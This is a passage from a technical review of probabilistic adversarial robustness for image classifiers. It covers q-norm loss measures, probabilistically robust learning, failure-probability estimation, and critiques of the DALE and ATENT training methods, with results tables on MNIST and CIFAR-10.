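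*Concept-Based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) samples from a Gibbs-type distribution and measures transfer, but does not restrict perturbations to an ε-ball. It extends the targeted attack of Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, whose soft prior favours images similar to one original. The new prior is a diffusion model (a generator that turns noise into images) fine-tuned on pictures of one object, such as a particular dog. A sample can therefore change the dog's pose or the background completely, as long as the result is still a plausible picture of that dog.

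Each object has five or six photographs and 30 generated images for training. For each pairing of 26 objects with 30 target labels, the attack draws ten images and keeps one, which makes 780 adversarial images. The surrogate, a ResNet-50, assigns the target label to 97.8% of them, compared with 59.2% when the distribution is centred on a single photograph. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under a condition on average distances, spreading out the image distribution brings it closer to the distribution that favours the target label, which would explain the gain.

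Transfer is much weaker. An attack counts as a success if the chosen label is among a hidden network's top five. The attack succeeds 6.1% of the time on average over eight networks, compared with 2.5% for the single-photograph version and 4.1% for DiffAttack, another attack based on a diffusion model. PGD is not among the baselines.

The rule for choosing among the ten draws matters more than the change of distribution. Zhang and colleagues test two rules, both of which select the draw on which the surrogate ranks the target label highest. If draws tie, one rule takes the draw with the highest probability for that label, which gives the 6.1% transfer rate, and the other takes the draw with the lowest, which gives 1.8%. In this experiment, the draws that did best on the surrogate also transferred best, so some maximisation after sampling helped.

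## Measuring robustness between random noise and the worst case

A successful PGD attack shows that the ε-ball contains at least one harmful perturbation, but not what fraction of the ball such perturbations fill. Random draws can measure that fraction, even when each draw is a weaker attack than PGD. The simplest measure based on random draws is the average loss under uniform noise, but even fragile networks score well on it because uniform noise is such a weak attack. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, propose a family of measures that runs from the average loss to the maximum.

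### The q-norm of the loss

For a number q ≥ 1, the q-norm of the loss is

‖L‖_q = ( E_u[ L(x+δ, y)^q ] )^(1/q)

where u is the uniform distribution on the ball. At q = 1 this is the average loss. A larger q gives high losses more weight, and as q → ∞ the norm approaches the maximum loss L_max. It can never exceed L_max. If a share f of the ball has a loss of at least L_max − η, the norm is at least (L_max − η)·f^(1/q), and f^(1/q) tends to 1 however small f is.

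Suppose the loss is 10 on 0.1% of the ball and 0.1 everywhere else:

| q | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ‖L‖_q | 0.11 | 0.33 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.3 | 9.9 |

If the dangerous region filled only 10^(−12) of the ball, the norm would be 0.63 at q = 10 and 7.6 at q = 100. So q roughly sets how small a region can be and still raise the norm noticeably. But the norm at a single q cannot distinguish a high loss in a small region from a lower loss over a larger one. For example, a network with a loss of 5.0 everywhere has the same 10-norm as the network in the table.

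The perturbations that contribute most to the norm follow a density proportional to L^q. Since L^q = exp(q·log L), this is a Gibbs distribution with log L in place of L and q in place of γ. DALE uses the case q = 1. Multiplying the loss by a constant leaves this density unchanged, so q, unlike γ, does not depend on the scale of the loss.

Using log L also helps on confidently classified images, where ∇L nearly vanishes. The gradient of log L is ∇L/L, and on such images L shrinks as fast as ∇L, so the ratio keeps its size. For the earlier CIFAR-10 image with p = 0.9999, the ordinary Gibbs distribution at γ = 1,000 is almost uniform noise, but a draw from the L^q density at q = 1,000 would lower the margin by about two thirds as much as FGSM does.

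### Path sampling

The obvious way to estimate the norm is to draw perturbations uniformly, average L^q over the draws and take the q-th root. In the example, there is a 61% chance that all 500 draws miss the dangerous region, in which case the estimate is 0.1 at every q. For large q, the estimate is essentially the highest loss among the draws.

Path sampling instead moves gradually from the uniform distribution to the density proportional to L^q. Let z(t) = E_u[L^t], and write E_t for an average over the density proportional to L^t. Differentiating gives

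d/dt log z(t) = E_t[log L]

Since z(0) = 1, integrating from 0 to q and dividing by q gives

log ‖L‖_q = (1/q) ∫₀^q E_t[log L] dt

The norm is therefore the geometric mean of the losses at draws collected while t rises evenly from 0 to q. In the example, the dangerous region's share of the probability rises past one half at t = 1.5. For q = 10, about 15% of the draws have a loss of 0.1 and 85% have a loss of 10. Their geometric mean is 0.1^0.15 × 10^0.85 = 5.0, which is the correct norm.

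Rice and colleagues take one draw at each value of t and start each Markov chain move from the previous draw. They use full Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, including the random momentum that HMCAM leaves out. The chain still has to reach the harmful perturbations, and gradients would not help it do so in the example, where the loss is flat on both sides of a jump. On a real network, the method relies on the loss rising gradually towards those perturbations.

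### Norms of trained networks

Rice and colleagues measured networks after ordinary training, training on uniform noise, and PGD adversarial training. They used ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. Path sampling took 100 draws of 20 leapfrog steps on MNIST and 50 draws of 10 steps on CIFAR-10, against 2,000 and 500 draws for plain averaging. The table gives norms averaged over test images:

| Network | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | q = 1,000, plain averaging | Loss under PGD |
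|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.043 | 0.160 | 1.420 | 4.456 | 0.268 | 11.649 |
| MNIST, noise | 0.032 | 0.088 | 0.692 | 2.133 | 0.154 | 7.363 |
| MNIST, PGD | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.101 | 0.187 | 0.081 | 0.270 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 1.216 | 18.142 |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 0.756 | 14.240 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 0.761 | 1.411 |

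The ranking of the CIFAR-10 networks depends on q. The noise-trained network has the lowest norm at q = 1 and q = 10. The PGD-trained network has the highest average loss, but its loss varies so little across the ball that it has the lowest norm by q = 100. The average loss and the PGD loss would not show where the order changes.

Rice and colleagues treat higher estimates as more accurate. This is reasonable for plain averaging, whose estimates tend to be too low because the q-th root is a concave function. Path sampling probably errs in the same direction, since a chain that lags behind t visits perturbations whose loss is too low. On CIFAR-10 at q = 1,000, t jumps by about 20 between draws, and the chain has only ten leapfrog steps to adjust.

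An exact norm at q = 1,000 could still be far below the maximum loss. If the loss is high only when each of the 3,072 pixel values lies in a particular half of its range, the high-loss region fills 2^(−3,072) of the ball, so it contributes only 2^(−3.072), or 12%, of its loss to the norm. With MNIST's 784 pixel values, it contributes 58%.

A test with far fewer dimensions fits this explanation. Rice and colleagues also varied how they flipped, rotated, scaled and cropped 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, which takes only a handful of numbers per image. The 1,000-norm of an ordinary network was 4.889, close to the highest loss they found, 5.625. Plain averaging gave 3.865, which was also much better than it did on pixel perturbations.

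They also trained MNIST networks to minimise the estimated norm. With q = 1,000, training on path-sampling estimates gave a PGD loss of 1.646, compared with 3.488 for training on plain averages with the same number of iterations. PGD training remained much better for large q. The PGD-trained network had a 100-norm of 0.101, compared with 0.239 for the best network trained on the norm itself. Training on the norm was difficult on CIFAR-10 because of the number of samples it needed.

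### Ignoring a small share of the ball

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, object that q has no clear relation to a network's robustness. They instead choose a tolerance ρ, the share of the ball that the defender will ignore. An image counts as a failure only if the model misclassifies more than a share ρ of its perturbations. For a general loss, they replace the maximum with the smallest number that the loss exceeds on at most a share ρ of the ball. In the example, this number is 0.1 for any ρ of at least 0.1%, and 10 for any smaller ρ.

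This quantity is hard to minimise directly, so their training method minimises an upper bound: the average loss over the fraction ρ of the ball where the loss is highest, known in finance as the conditional value at risk (CVaR). With ρ = 1%, the dangerous region in the example makes up a tenth of that fraction, so the average is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.09. The method draws perturbations uniformly from the ball, finds the loss threshold for the worst fraction ρ, and trains only on draws whose loss exceeds it.

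Robey and colleagues prove that probabilistic robustness can reduce accuracy very little. For two Gaussian classes with an ℓ2 ball in d dimensions, the accuracy gap between the best probabilistically robust linear classifier and the best ordinary one shrinks as 1/√d for any fixed ρ above zero. The gap does not vanish for worst-case robustness. But the loss is small because most perturbations in the ball barely move an image in the direction that matters for the classification. In 3,072 dimensions, 99% of them move it by less than about 4% of ε in that direction.

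On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they tested each image with 100 uniform draws. Their network classified at least 99 correctly for 88.55% of images, compared with 82.32% for a PGD-trained network and 79.17% for an ordinary one. Its clean accuracy was 93.82%, against 84.38% for PGD training. Its accuracy under PGD was 0.71%. (A hundred draws test a 1% tolerance only roughly. An image with a true failure share of 2% still passes about 40% of the time.)

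Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, reach a different ranking after comparing 13 training methods across 229 models. They conclude that adversarial training mostly beats methods designed for random perturbations, even at resisting random perturbations. The disagreement comes largely from the denominator. *PRBench* counts only images that the model classifies correctly without noise, while Robey and colleagues count all test images. The last column below converts the benchmark's CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 by multiplying by clean accuracy. Figures are in per cent, for uniform noise of size 0.03 and a 1% tolerance:

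| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust share of correctly classified images | Robust share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 89.82 | 85.2 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 94.90 | 89.4 |
| CVaR | 89.91 | 92.56 | 83.2 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 98.01 | 82.2 |

The PGD-trained network ranks first of these four by the benchmark's measure but last when all images are counted, which is normally what matters to someone choosing a model. Its advantage is clearer when the noise is larger than in training. At a noise size of 0.12, it is right on about 80% of all draws, compared with 66% for the noise-trained network. Under AutoAttack, it has 46.34% accuracy, while the other three have zero.

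### Estimating the probability of failure

Uniform draws can measure a failure share of 1%, but not one of 10^(−12). *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes that, for engineering models in general, estimating a probability near 10^(−r) with 10% error takes about 10^(r+2) plain draws. The 0.1% region in the example would need about 100,000 draws.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) avoids this with multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The method works as follows:

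1. Draw perturbations uniformly and score each by the best wrong label's score minus the true label's.
2. Keep the top 10% and note the lowest score among them.
3. Replace the rest with copies of the survivors, and move the copies at random without letting them fall below that score.
4. Repeat until the noted score reaches zero, where the label changes, and multiply the shares kept.

When each round keeps 10% of the samples, estimating a failure probability of 10^(−12) takes about twelve rounds. At that setting the estimates depend little on the number of random moves per round, but they depend on it heavily when each round keeps 25% or 50%. In these tests, the estimates could be checked against plain sampling only for probabilities above about 10^(−6.5), because plain sampling did not work below that.

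An upper bound can sometimes replace an estimate. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang and colleagues bound the probability of staying correct using the KL divergence between their Gaussian prior and a density proportional to exp(c₂L). Writing out the divergence makes c₂ and the normalising constants cancel, which leaves

P(failure) ≤ E[L] / ℓ

where ℓ is the lowest loss of any misclassified perturbation and the average is over the prior. This is Markov's inequality, and it holds whatever the temperature of the attack. On the uniform ball, the same inequality applied to L^q gives

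P(failure) ≤ ( ‖L‖_q / ℓ )^q

If the model in the example errs only in the 0.1% region, then ℓ is 10 and the bound is 1.1% at q = 1 and 0.11% at q = 2. So the q-norm is related to the failure probability, which partly answers the objection from Robey's group.

For the cross-entropy loss, ℓ is at least log 2, or about 0.69, because a prediction can be wrong only if the true label's probability is at most one half. An image with a 10-norm of 0.16, the average for the ordinary MNIST network, would have a failure share of at most about 4 in 10 million. This bound is not guaranteed when the norm is estimated, because path sampling may underestimate it.

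### Intelligent attackers and accidental noise

A low failure probability offers little protection against an attacker who can follow gradients to the rare perturbations that cause errors. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Among the images it classified correctly without noise, the model stayed correct on 99.30% of uniform draws but on only 6.33% of images under ten-step PGD.

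Wang and colleagues reply that some disturbances, such as sensor noise, occur without an attacker, and that some attackers only try random noise. In these cases, the share of the perturbation ball that causes errors matters more than the worst point in it. A random attacker can still improve the odds by trying repeatedly. If 0.1% of the ball causes errors, a thousand independent tries have a 63% chance of causing at least one.

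The reply also depends on knowing how the noise is distributed, and real noise may not be uniform. Wang and colleagues therefore search a family of distributions for the one that causes the most errors. A small neural network sets the parameters of a mixture of Gaussians on a coarse grid, and interpolation enlarges each draw to the size of the image. Rice's norms instead keep the distribution fixed and vary the weight given to high losses. If the family included every distribution on the ball, the result would equal worst-case accuracy.

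At 8/255, the learned distributions lowered the share of correct answers from 99.30% to between 86.51% and 95.01%, depending on what information the distribution could use. The search evidently misses worse distributions, although Wang and colleagues call the measure conservative. A distribution that can depend on the image as well as its label should be at least as harmful as one that depends only on the label, yet the share rose from 86.51% to 90.98%. Searching over full-size perturbations, without the coarse grid, lowered the share to 78.50%, but Wang and colleagues found this version unstable to train.

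Their tests on natural disturbances show that uniform noise can be a misleading measure of robustness. An ordinary ResNet-18 kept 97.2% of its correct answers under uniform noise at 16/255 but only 73.7% under the mildest level of motion blur, which can move an image outside the 16/255 ball. A PGD-trained version kept 89.3% under the same blur, but its accuracy on clean images was 72.4%, compared with 87.7% for the ordinary network, so both classified about 65% of the blurred images correctly.

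## Training on Langevin samples: the DALE algorithm

To withstand gradient attacks, a model needs to train on perturbations close to the worst case. In 2021, Robey and colleagues argued that draws from a suitable distribution can replace the worst perturbation, and they based a training method, Dual Adversarial Learning (DALE), on this idea. On CIFAR-10, DALE is slightly more accurate under PGD attack than the baselines they ran, and it can keep more clean accuracy. But the theory does not justify the distribution DALE tries to sample from, and the sampler adds so little noise that it behaves almost exactly like PGD.

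DALE looks for the most robust model whose average loss on clean images stays within a limit r:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x+δ, y) ], subject to E[L(x, y)] ≤ r

The sampling argument concerns only the inner maximum.

### From a maximum to a density

The maximum loss in the ball is the smallest number t such that L(x+δ, y) ≤ t for every allowed δ. This definition replaces a search over perturbations with a problem that has one unknown and infinitely many constraints, which mathematicians call semi-infinite. Now attach a price λ(δ) ≥ 0 to breaking each constraint. The quantity to minimise over t becomes

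t + ∫ λ(δ)·[L(x+δ, y) − t] dδ = t·(1 − ∫λ) + ∫ λ(δ)·L(x+δ, y) dδ

Unless the prices integrate to 1, some choice of t makes this arbitrarily negative. The useful price functions are therefore probability densities on the ball, and what remains is the average loss under λ. Making it as high as possible gives

max over δ of L(x+δ, y) = sup over densities λ of E_λ[L]

The problem on the right is linear in λ, however irregular the loss is. Robey and colleagues write a maximum in place of the "sup", which is the lowest number that the objective cannot exceed for any density. Since a density cannot put all its probability on one point, they conclude that the best λ is spread out and that training does not require finding the worst perturbation.

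But usually there is no best λ, because a density cannot put all its probability on maximisers that have zero volume. Take a loss that rises evenly from 0 to 1 along an interval of length 1. A uniform density on the last tenth of the interval has an average loss of 0.95, and one on the last hundredth has 0.995. Narrowing the density further always helps, and the average never reaches 1. (A loss with a flat top is an exception, because any density on the flat part is optimal.)

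### The closed form needs a limit on concentration

The paper's formula for the optimal density depends on an upper bound on ∫λ², which measures how concentrated the density is. The proof starts with an optimal density, uses the fact that its ∫λ² is finite, and adds an upper bound that this density satisfies. This assumes that there is an optimal density, but usually none exists.

Once a bound is in place, the problem does have a solution. Imposing the bound has the same effect as subtracting a penalty, so that the attacker maximises

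E_λ[L] − (c/2)·∫λ²

Let μ be the multiplier that keeps the total probability at 1. At each δ, the derivative with respect to λ(δ) is L − cλ − μ. Setting it to zero and ruling out negative densities gives

λ(δ) = [L(x+δ, y) − μ]₊ / c

where [z]₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The density is zero wherever the loss is below μ and grows in proportion to the excess above it. The same calculation with a KL penalty gives the Gibbs distribution.

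For the evenly rising loss, c = 0.02 gives μ = 0.8 and an average loss of 0.93, while c = 0.0002 gives μ = 0.98 and an average loss of 0.993. The average stays below the maximum loss for every positive c, so the formula solves a softened version of the worst-case problem.

The duality result shows that the two problems have the same value, which allows a defender to work with approximate maxima. Suppose that, for every model, the sampled perturbations have an average loss within η of the worst case. The sampled objective is then at most η below the worst-case objective and never above it, so a model that minimises the sampled objective has a worst-case loss at most η above the best possible. But the sampler still has to reach nearly the maximum loss, which is also the difficulty with PGD.

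### The density DALE aims for

In practice c and μ are unknown and differ from image to image. DALE sets μ = 0, which makes the density proportional to the loss. Robey and colleagues call this choice over-smoothed. For the evenly rising loss, sampling from this density gives an average loss of 0.67, compared with 0.5 for uniform noise.

In high dimensions, even a perfect sampler for a density proportional to the loss L would train the model on what is essentially uniform noise. The average loss under this density is E_u[L²]/E_u[L], where u is the uniform distribution. This exceeds the average under uniform noise by the variance of the loss under uniform noise divided by its mean. For the CIFAR-10 image from the earlier linear example, with gradient entries of size 0.01 and an assumed mean loss of 1, the excess is about 0.0001, while FGSM raises the loss by 0.96.

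A high threshold μ would give a much stronger attack. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all perturbations with a loss above such a threshold have a loss just above it, so a typical draw would have a loss of about μ. But the density would be zero over almost the whole ball, and a sampler that started where it is zero would have no gradient to follow. Robey and colleagues also note that the truncated density is hard to sample from, which is one of their reasons for using μ = 0.

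### Two versions of the sampler

The algorithm box in the 2021 paper gives a projected Langevin step on the logarithm of the loss:

δ ← Π( δ + h·∇log L(x+δ, y) + √(2hT)·ξ )

Here h is the step size, T is a temperature, and ξ contains an independent draw from a Laplace distribution of scale 1 for each pixel value. Each draw has variance 2, so for small steps the 2h/s² rule gives a density proportional to L^(1/(2T)). The intended density is proportional to L, which requires T = 1/2.

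The update displayed in the paper's main text puts the noise inside a sign function:

δ ← Π( δ + h·sign( ∇log L(x+δ, y) + √(2hT)·ξ ) )

The algorithm box in Robey's thesis also has the noise inside the sign. This form comes from Hamiltonian dynamics with Laplace momentum, which uses signed steps. It also fits the results better. At the PGD baseline's step size of h = 2/255 and a loss of 1, raw gradient entries of 0.01 would move each pixel value by only 0.25% of ε per step, so ten steps would make a very weak attack. The raw version would need a much larger h, but neither document gives DALE's step size.

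The version with the sign can sample correctly if b, the coefficient of ξ, is large enough. For a gradient entry g of log L, the step goes uphill with probability 1 − ½·e^(−|g|/b). When b is much larger than |g|, the average step is about h·g/b and its variance is about h², so the inverse temperature relative to log L is 2/(hb). Sampling in proportion to the loss therefore requires b = 2/h, or 255 at h = 2/255. The paper's coefficient, √(2hT), shrinks as h gets smaller, when it should grow.

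### How much noise DALE uses

Robey and colleagues tried noise coefficients from 10⁻¹ down to 10⁻⁶ and chose 10⁻⁴ for CIFAR-10 and 10⁻³ for MNIST. Both are far too small to sample from the intended density.

With the noise outside the sign and h = 2/255, a coefficient of 10⁻⁴ makes T about 6 × 10⁻⁷. The sampler would then target a density proportional to roughly L^780,000, and the noise in each step would have a standard deviation of about 0.5% of ε. Sampling in proportion to L would require a coefficient of 0.089, almost 900 times as large.

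When the noise is added inside the sign function, a noise coefficient of 10⁻⁴ can reverse a pixel's step only if the gradient entry for that pixel is also tiny. The probability of a reversal is 18% for an entry of 10⁻⁴ and about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for an entry of 0.01. DALE therefore takes the same steps as PGD except on pixels that hardly affect the loss. The logarithm also makes almost no difference, because it leaves the signs of the gradient unchanged.

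The sweep over coefficients is the paper's only ablation of the noise. Robey and colleagues report that robust accuracy began to fall when the coefficient exceeded 10⁻⁴, but they give no figures and no result without noise. The sweep suggests that noise large enough for correct sampling lowers robust accuracy, and it is no evidence that a little noise helps. Abram's results are consistent with this. Its noise on CIFAR-10 was about 2,500 times larger than DALE's would be if added outside the sign function, and Abram gave little resistance to PGD, though the two methods differ in other ways.

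To show that DALE finds different perturbations from PGD, the paper plots MNIST perturbations along the two directions in which the training images vary most. DALE's perturbations vary less along the second direction than those of PGD and FGSM, and the paper interprets this as a sign of strength. However, images may vary a lot in directions that barely affect the loss. The perturbations also come from the last iteration of each method's own training, so they attack different networks. Comparing the losses each method reaches on one fixed network would have been more informative.

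### A close relative of TRADES

On CIFAR-10, DALE does not look for perturbations with a high cross-entropy loss. It looks for those with a large KL divergence between the model's predictions on the clean and the perturbed image. Training then minimises

divergence + ν·(cross-entropy loss on the clean image)

(The thesis's algorithm starts each perturbation at δ = 0, where the divergence is zero and its logarithm is undefined. Working code has to start slightly away from zero or add a small constant.)

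TRADES minimises almost the same quantity. The TRADES baseline in the paper uses the clean loss plus six times the divergence, and dividing this by six gives DALE's objective with ν ≈ 0.17. The main difference is that DALE adjusts ν during training:

ν ← [ν + k·(clean loss − r)]₊

where k is a small step size, 0.001 on CIFAR-10. The weight on clean accuracy rises while the clean loss is above the limit and falls once it drops below. In the run that the paper plots, ν rises early in training until the model meets the limit, and then declines, leaving more weight on robustness.

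Robey and colleagues prove that, with high probability, some minimiser of the final objective has an expected clean loss on new images of at most the limit r plus an error that shrinks as the training set grows. Penalty methods with a fixed weight usually have a guarantee only for the weighted sum. The proof assumes exact worst-case perturbations and an exact minimum over θ, so it does not cover DALE's sampler or the training of a deep network.

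### Results on CIFAR-10

All models in the table are ResNet-18 networks trained for ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, and both accuracies are in per cent. MART is a training method that gives extra weight to images the model misclassifies.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.8 | 48.1 | 288 |
| TRADES | 80.7 | 49.6 | 422 |
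| MART | 78.9 | 49.8 | 314 |
| DALE, limit 0.5 | 86.0 | 48.4 | 421 |
| DALE, limit 0.8 | 85.0 | 50.1 | 423 |
| DALE, limit 1.1 | 82.1 | 51.7 | 421 |

With a limit of 0.8, DALE beats PGD training by 1.2 points on clean images and 2.0 points under attack, but each pass through the data takes almost 50% longer. With a limit of 1.1, it beats TRADES by 1.4 and 2.1 points, and each pass takes the same time. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the differences under ten-step PGD are smaller: accuracy is 94.5% for DALE, 94.0% for TRADES and 93.1% for PGD training.

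The limit has a large effect. At 0.1, clean accuracy is 93.0% and robust accuracy is 1.5%. At 0.3, they are 88.7% and 31.2%. (The paper's sweep over limits gives a clean accuracy of 83.8% at 0.8, not 85.0%, with identical figures under attack, so one of the two is probably a misprint. At 0.7 the model reaches 85.3% and 50.3%, so DALE does exceed 85% and 50% together.)

On ResNet-50, the larger of the two networks tested, loosening the limit from 0.6 to 1.1 lowers clean accuracy from 86.1% to 80.4% and robust accuracy from 52.0% to 49.9%. The drop in robust accuracy contradicts the paper's statement that a looser limit lowers clean accuracy and raises robustness on both networks.

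DALE's baselines may also be weak. In experiments by Phan's group, ResNet-18s trained with PGD and with TRADES were both more accurate under 200 steps of PGD than DALE's best ResNet-18 was under 20. The two groups used different training settings, but their figures for PGD training differ by about four points, which is more than DALE's lead over its baselines.

### Where the gain comes from

Robey and colleagues attribute much of DALE's robustness to the adjustable weight, because fixed weights from 0.1 to 1.0 gave robust accuracies of only 45.7% to 49.5%. But at similar clean accuracy, the fixed weights do at least as well:

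| Version of DALE | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight 0.1 | 86.4 | 49.5 |
| Fixed weight 0.2 | 86.8 | 49.3 |
| Adjusted weight, limit 0.4 | 86.4 | 44.3 |
| Adjusted weight, limit 0.5 | 86.0 | 48.4 |
| Adjusted weight, limit 0.6 | 85.6 | 49.0 |

Both fixed weights beat all three adjusted versions on robust accuracy, with equal or higher clean accuracy. The adjusted versions do better under attack only with looser limits, where clean accuracy is lower. A fixed weight below 0.1 might well reach the same results, since it would also emphasize clean images less, but the sweep doesn't go that low. Adjusting the weight is still convenient, because a developer can state an acceptable clean loss instead of searching for the right ν.

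The TRADES baseline has clean accuracy about six points lower than the two fixed-weight runs in the table, although its robust accuracy of 49.6% is almost the same and its objective corresponds to ν ≈ 0.17, between their two weights. The adjustable weight cannot explain this gap, and the noise is probably too small to. One possible cause is the factor of six between the two objectives. If the learning rate and the penalty on large weights stay the same, dividing the objective by six makes the penalty six times stronger relative to the loss. A TRADES run with the rescaled objective would test this.

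Another ablation, which Robey repeats in his thesis, varies the number of inner steps during training. DALE uses a clean-loss limit of 1.0 here, and robust accuracy is again under 20-step PGD:

| Inner steps | PGD training: clean | PGD training: robust | DALE: clean | DALE: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9 | 23.7 | 87.2 | 39.0 |
| 2 | 90.9 | 36.6 | 85.4 | 47.1 |
| 3 | 87.7 | 41.5 | 84.0 | 50.2 |
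| 5 | 83.6 | 47.9 | 82.5 | 50.7 |
| 10 | 83.8 | 48.1 | 82.2 | 51.2 |
| 20 | 83.0 | 48.3 | 81.0 | 51.4 |

DALE leads by 15 points with one step and by about 3 points with ten or more. Three DALE steps give more robustness than 20 PGD steps, so DALE could save computation.

Much of DALE's lead at low step counts may come from the step size. If the PGD baseline keeps its step of 2/255, it needs four steps to reach the edge of the ball from its centre, and its robust accuracy levels off at about five. With fewer steps, it would train on perturbations that are too small. If DALE's step was larger than 2/255, that alone would help it there. FGSM training takes a single step across the full ε and reaches 40.7% accuracy under PGD attack, slightly more than DALE does with one step, but DALE has much higher clean accuracy (87.2% compared with 72.6%).

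The comparison with PGD also varies the loss, the treatment of clean images and the noise together. Running DALE with T = 0 would isolate the effect of the noise. Running PGD training on the divergence, with the same adjustable weight, would show whether DALE keeps any advantage when the objectives match.

### Attacks missing from the tests

Robey and colleagues tested the models only against FGSM and PGD with 10 or 20 steps. They also chose the hyperparameters by accuracy under PGD on held-out images, and according to the thesis, the reported model is the checkpoint that did best on those images. This selection favours settings that happen to resist PGD, for both DALE and the baselines.

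Robey and colleagues did not test the models against AutoAttack, Square Attack or perturbations transferred from other models. In the results from Phan's group, a TRADES network's accuracy was 3.3 points lower under AutoAttack than under 200-step PGD. DALE's largest lead over TRADES is 2.1 points, so a modest difference in how the two methods respond to stronger attacks could put TRADES ahead. Robey and colleagues also did not test the models on random draws from the ball, although an exact sampler for DALE's intended density would produce almost the same perturbations as those draws.

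## Training with an entropy term: ATENT and randomised attackers

In DALE, the temperature appears only in the sampler. Two other methods include it in the training problem, which makes the attacker's distribution a Gibbs distribution. ATENT trains one network against such an attacker, while FRAT trains several networks and lets the defender choose among them at random.

### ATENT's density and updates

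Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, adapted a method called Entropy-SGD, which looks for network weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Their method, Adversarial Training with Entropy (ATENT), changes the inputs instead. It draws perturbations from the density

p(δ) ∝ exp( L(x+δ, y) − (c/2)·‖δ‖² )

This is a Gibbs density with γ = 1 and a Gaussian prior in place of the hard ε-ball. The constant c sets the penalty on distance. Jagatap and colleagues call this constant γ, but it is not an inverse temperature. In their ℓ2 experiments, they chose c so that the final perturbations were about ε long.

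For each batch, ATENT starts from a small random perturbation and repeats a Langevin step K times:

δ ← δ + h·(∇L(x+δ, y) − cδ) + ω·√(2h)·w

Here w is standard Gaussian noise and ω scales it. ATENT then averages the losses along the path and takes one gradient step on the network's parameters θ. The last point has 90% of the weight in this average, so the network trains mostly on the end of the path, as in PGD training.

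For ℓ∞ attacks, a penalty on the ℓ∞ norm did not work, because its gradient acts only on the pixel value that has moved furthest. Jagatap and colleagues replaced the penalty with clipping at the final step.

They describe the objective as the average loss under p, but the update follows the gradient of a different quantity. Since p depends on θ, the gradient of the average loss is E_p[(1 + L − L̄)·∇_θL], where L̄ is the average loss. This is Abram's covariance formula at γ = 1. The paper's appendix has 1 + L in place of 1 + L − L̄, because it leaves out the derivative of the normalising constant. The algorithm uses neither weight. It treats the perturbations as fixed and estimates E_p[∇_θL], which is the exact gradient of

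log ∫ exp( L(x+δ, y) − (c/2)·‖δ‖² ) dδ

By the entropy identity, this is, up to a constant, the highest average loss an attacker can reach after subtracting a penalty for its divergence from the Gaussian prior. So ATENT's update minimises an entropy-regularised loss, though not the one in the paper.

### Almost no noise

The sampler also runs at a much lower temperature than the density implies. The noise in each step has variance 2hω², so the 2h/s² rule gives an inverse temperature of 1/ω². In the main experiments ω is 0.001, which makes it a million instead of 1. (If the code averages the loss over a batch, as the printed algorithm does, the figure for each image's own loss is between about 8,000 and 20,000.)

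True draws at γ = 1 would be useless for training. In the ℓ2 experiment on MNIST, c is 0.05, so the Gaussian prior has a standard deviation of 4.5, while pixel values run from 0 to 1. A typical draw from the prior has a length of 125, while the attack budget is 2. With ω = 0.001, the noise ATENT adds over all 40 steps has a total length of about 0.125. ATENT is therefore close to ordinary gradient ascent on the loss minus a distance penalty.

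The ℓ∞ version as printed takes raw gradient steps with step size h = 0.007 on CIFAR-10. With gradient entries of size 0.01, ten such steps would move each pixel value by about 2% of ε, far too little to produce the robustness the paper reports. The code probably takes the sign of the gradient, as TRADES does.

### Results for ATENT

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The MNIST networks are small convolutional networks, and the CIFAR-10 network is a Wide ResNet-34-10.

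| Data and budget | Attack | PGD training | TRADES | ATENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2, ε = 2 | None | 98.76 | 97.54 | 98.66 |
| | PGD, 40 steps, 10 restarts | 72.94 | 76.08 | 77.21 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | None | 99.36 | 99.48 | 99.45 |
| | PGD, 20 steps | 96.01 | 96.07 | 96.44 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | None | 87.30 | 84.92 | 85.67 |
| | PGD, 20 steps | 47.04 | 56.61 | 57.23 |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 49.27 | 62.67 | 62.34 |

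ATENT's ten-point lead over PGD training on CIFAR-10 is almost entirely due to when training stops. Adversarially trained networks lose robustness if trained for too long, and stopping PGD training early raises its accuracy from 47.04% to 56.80%. That reduces ATENT's lead to 0.43 points, and MART does slightly better than ATENT, at 57.39%. Jagatap and colleagues also searched for ATENT's best stopping point and reported its peak robust test accuracy, which favours their method a little.

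Entropy-SGD, which steers the weights towards wide valleys of the loss, did not make the network robust to changes in the input on MNIST. Under PGD with the ℓ2 budget, it scored 19.12%, compared with 19.40% for ordinary training.

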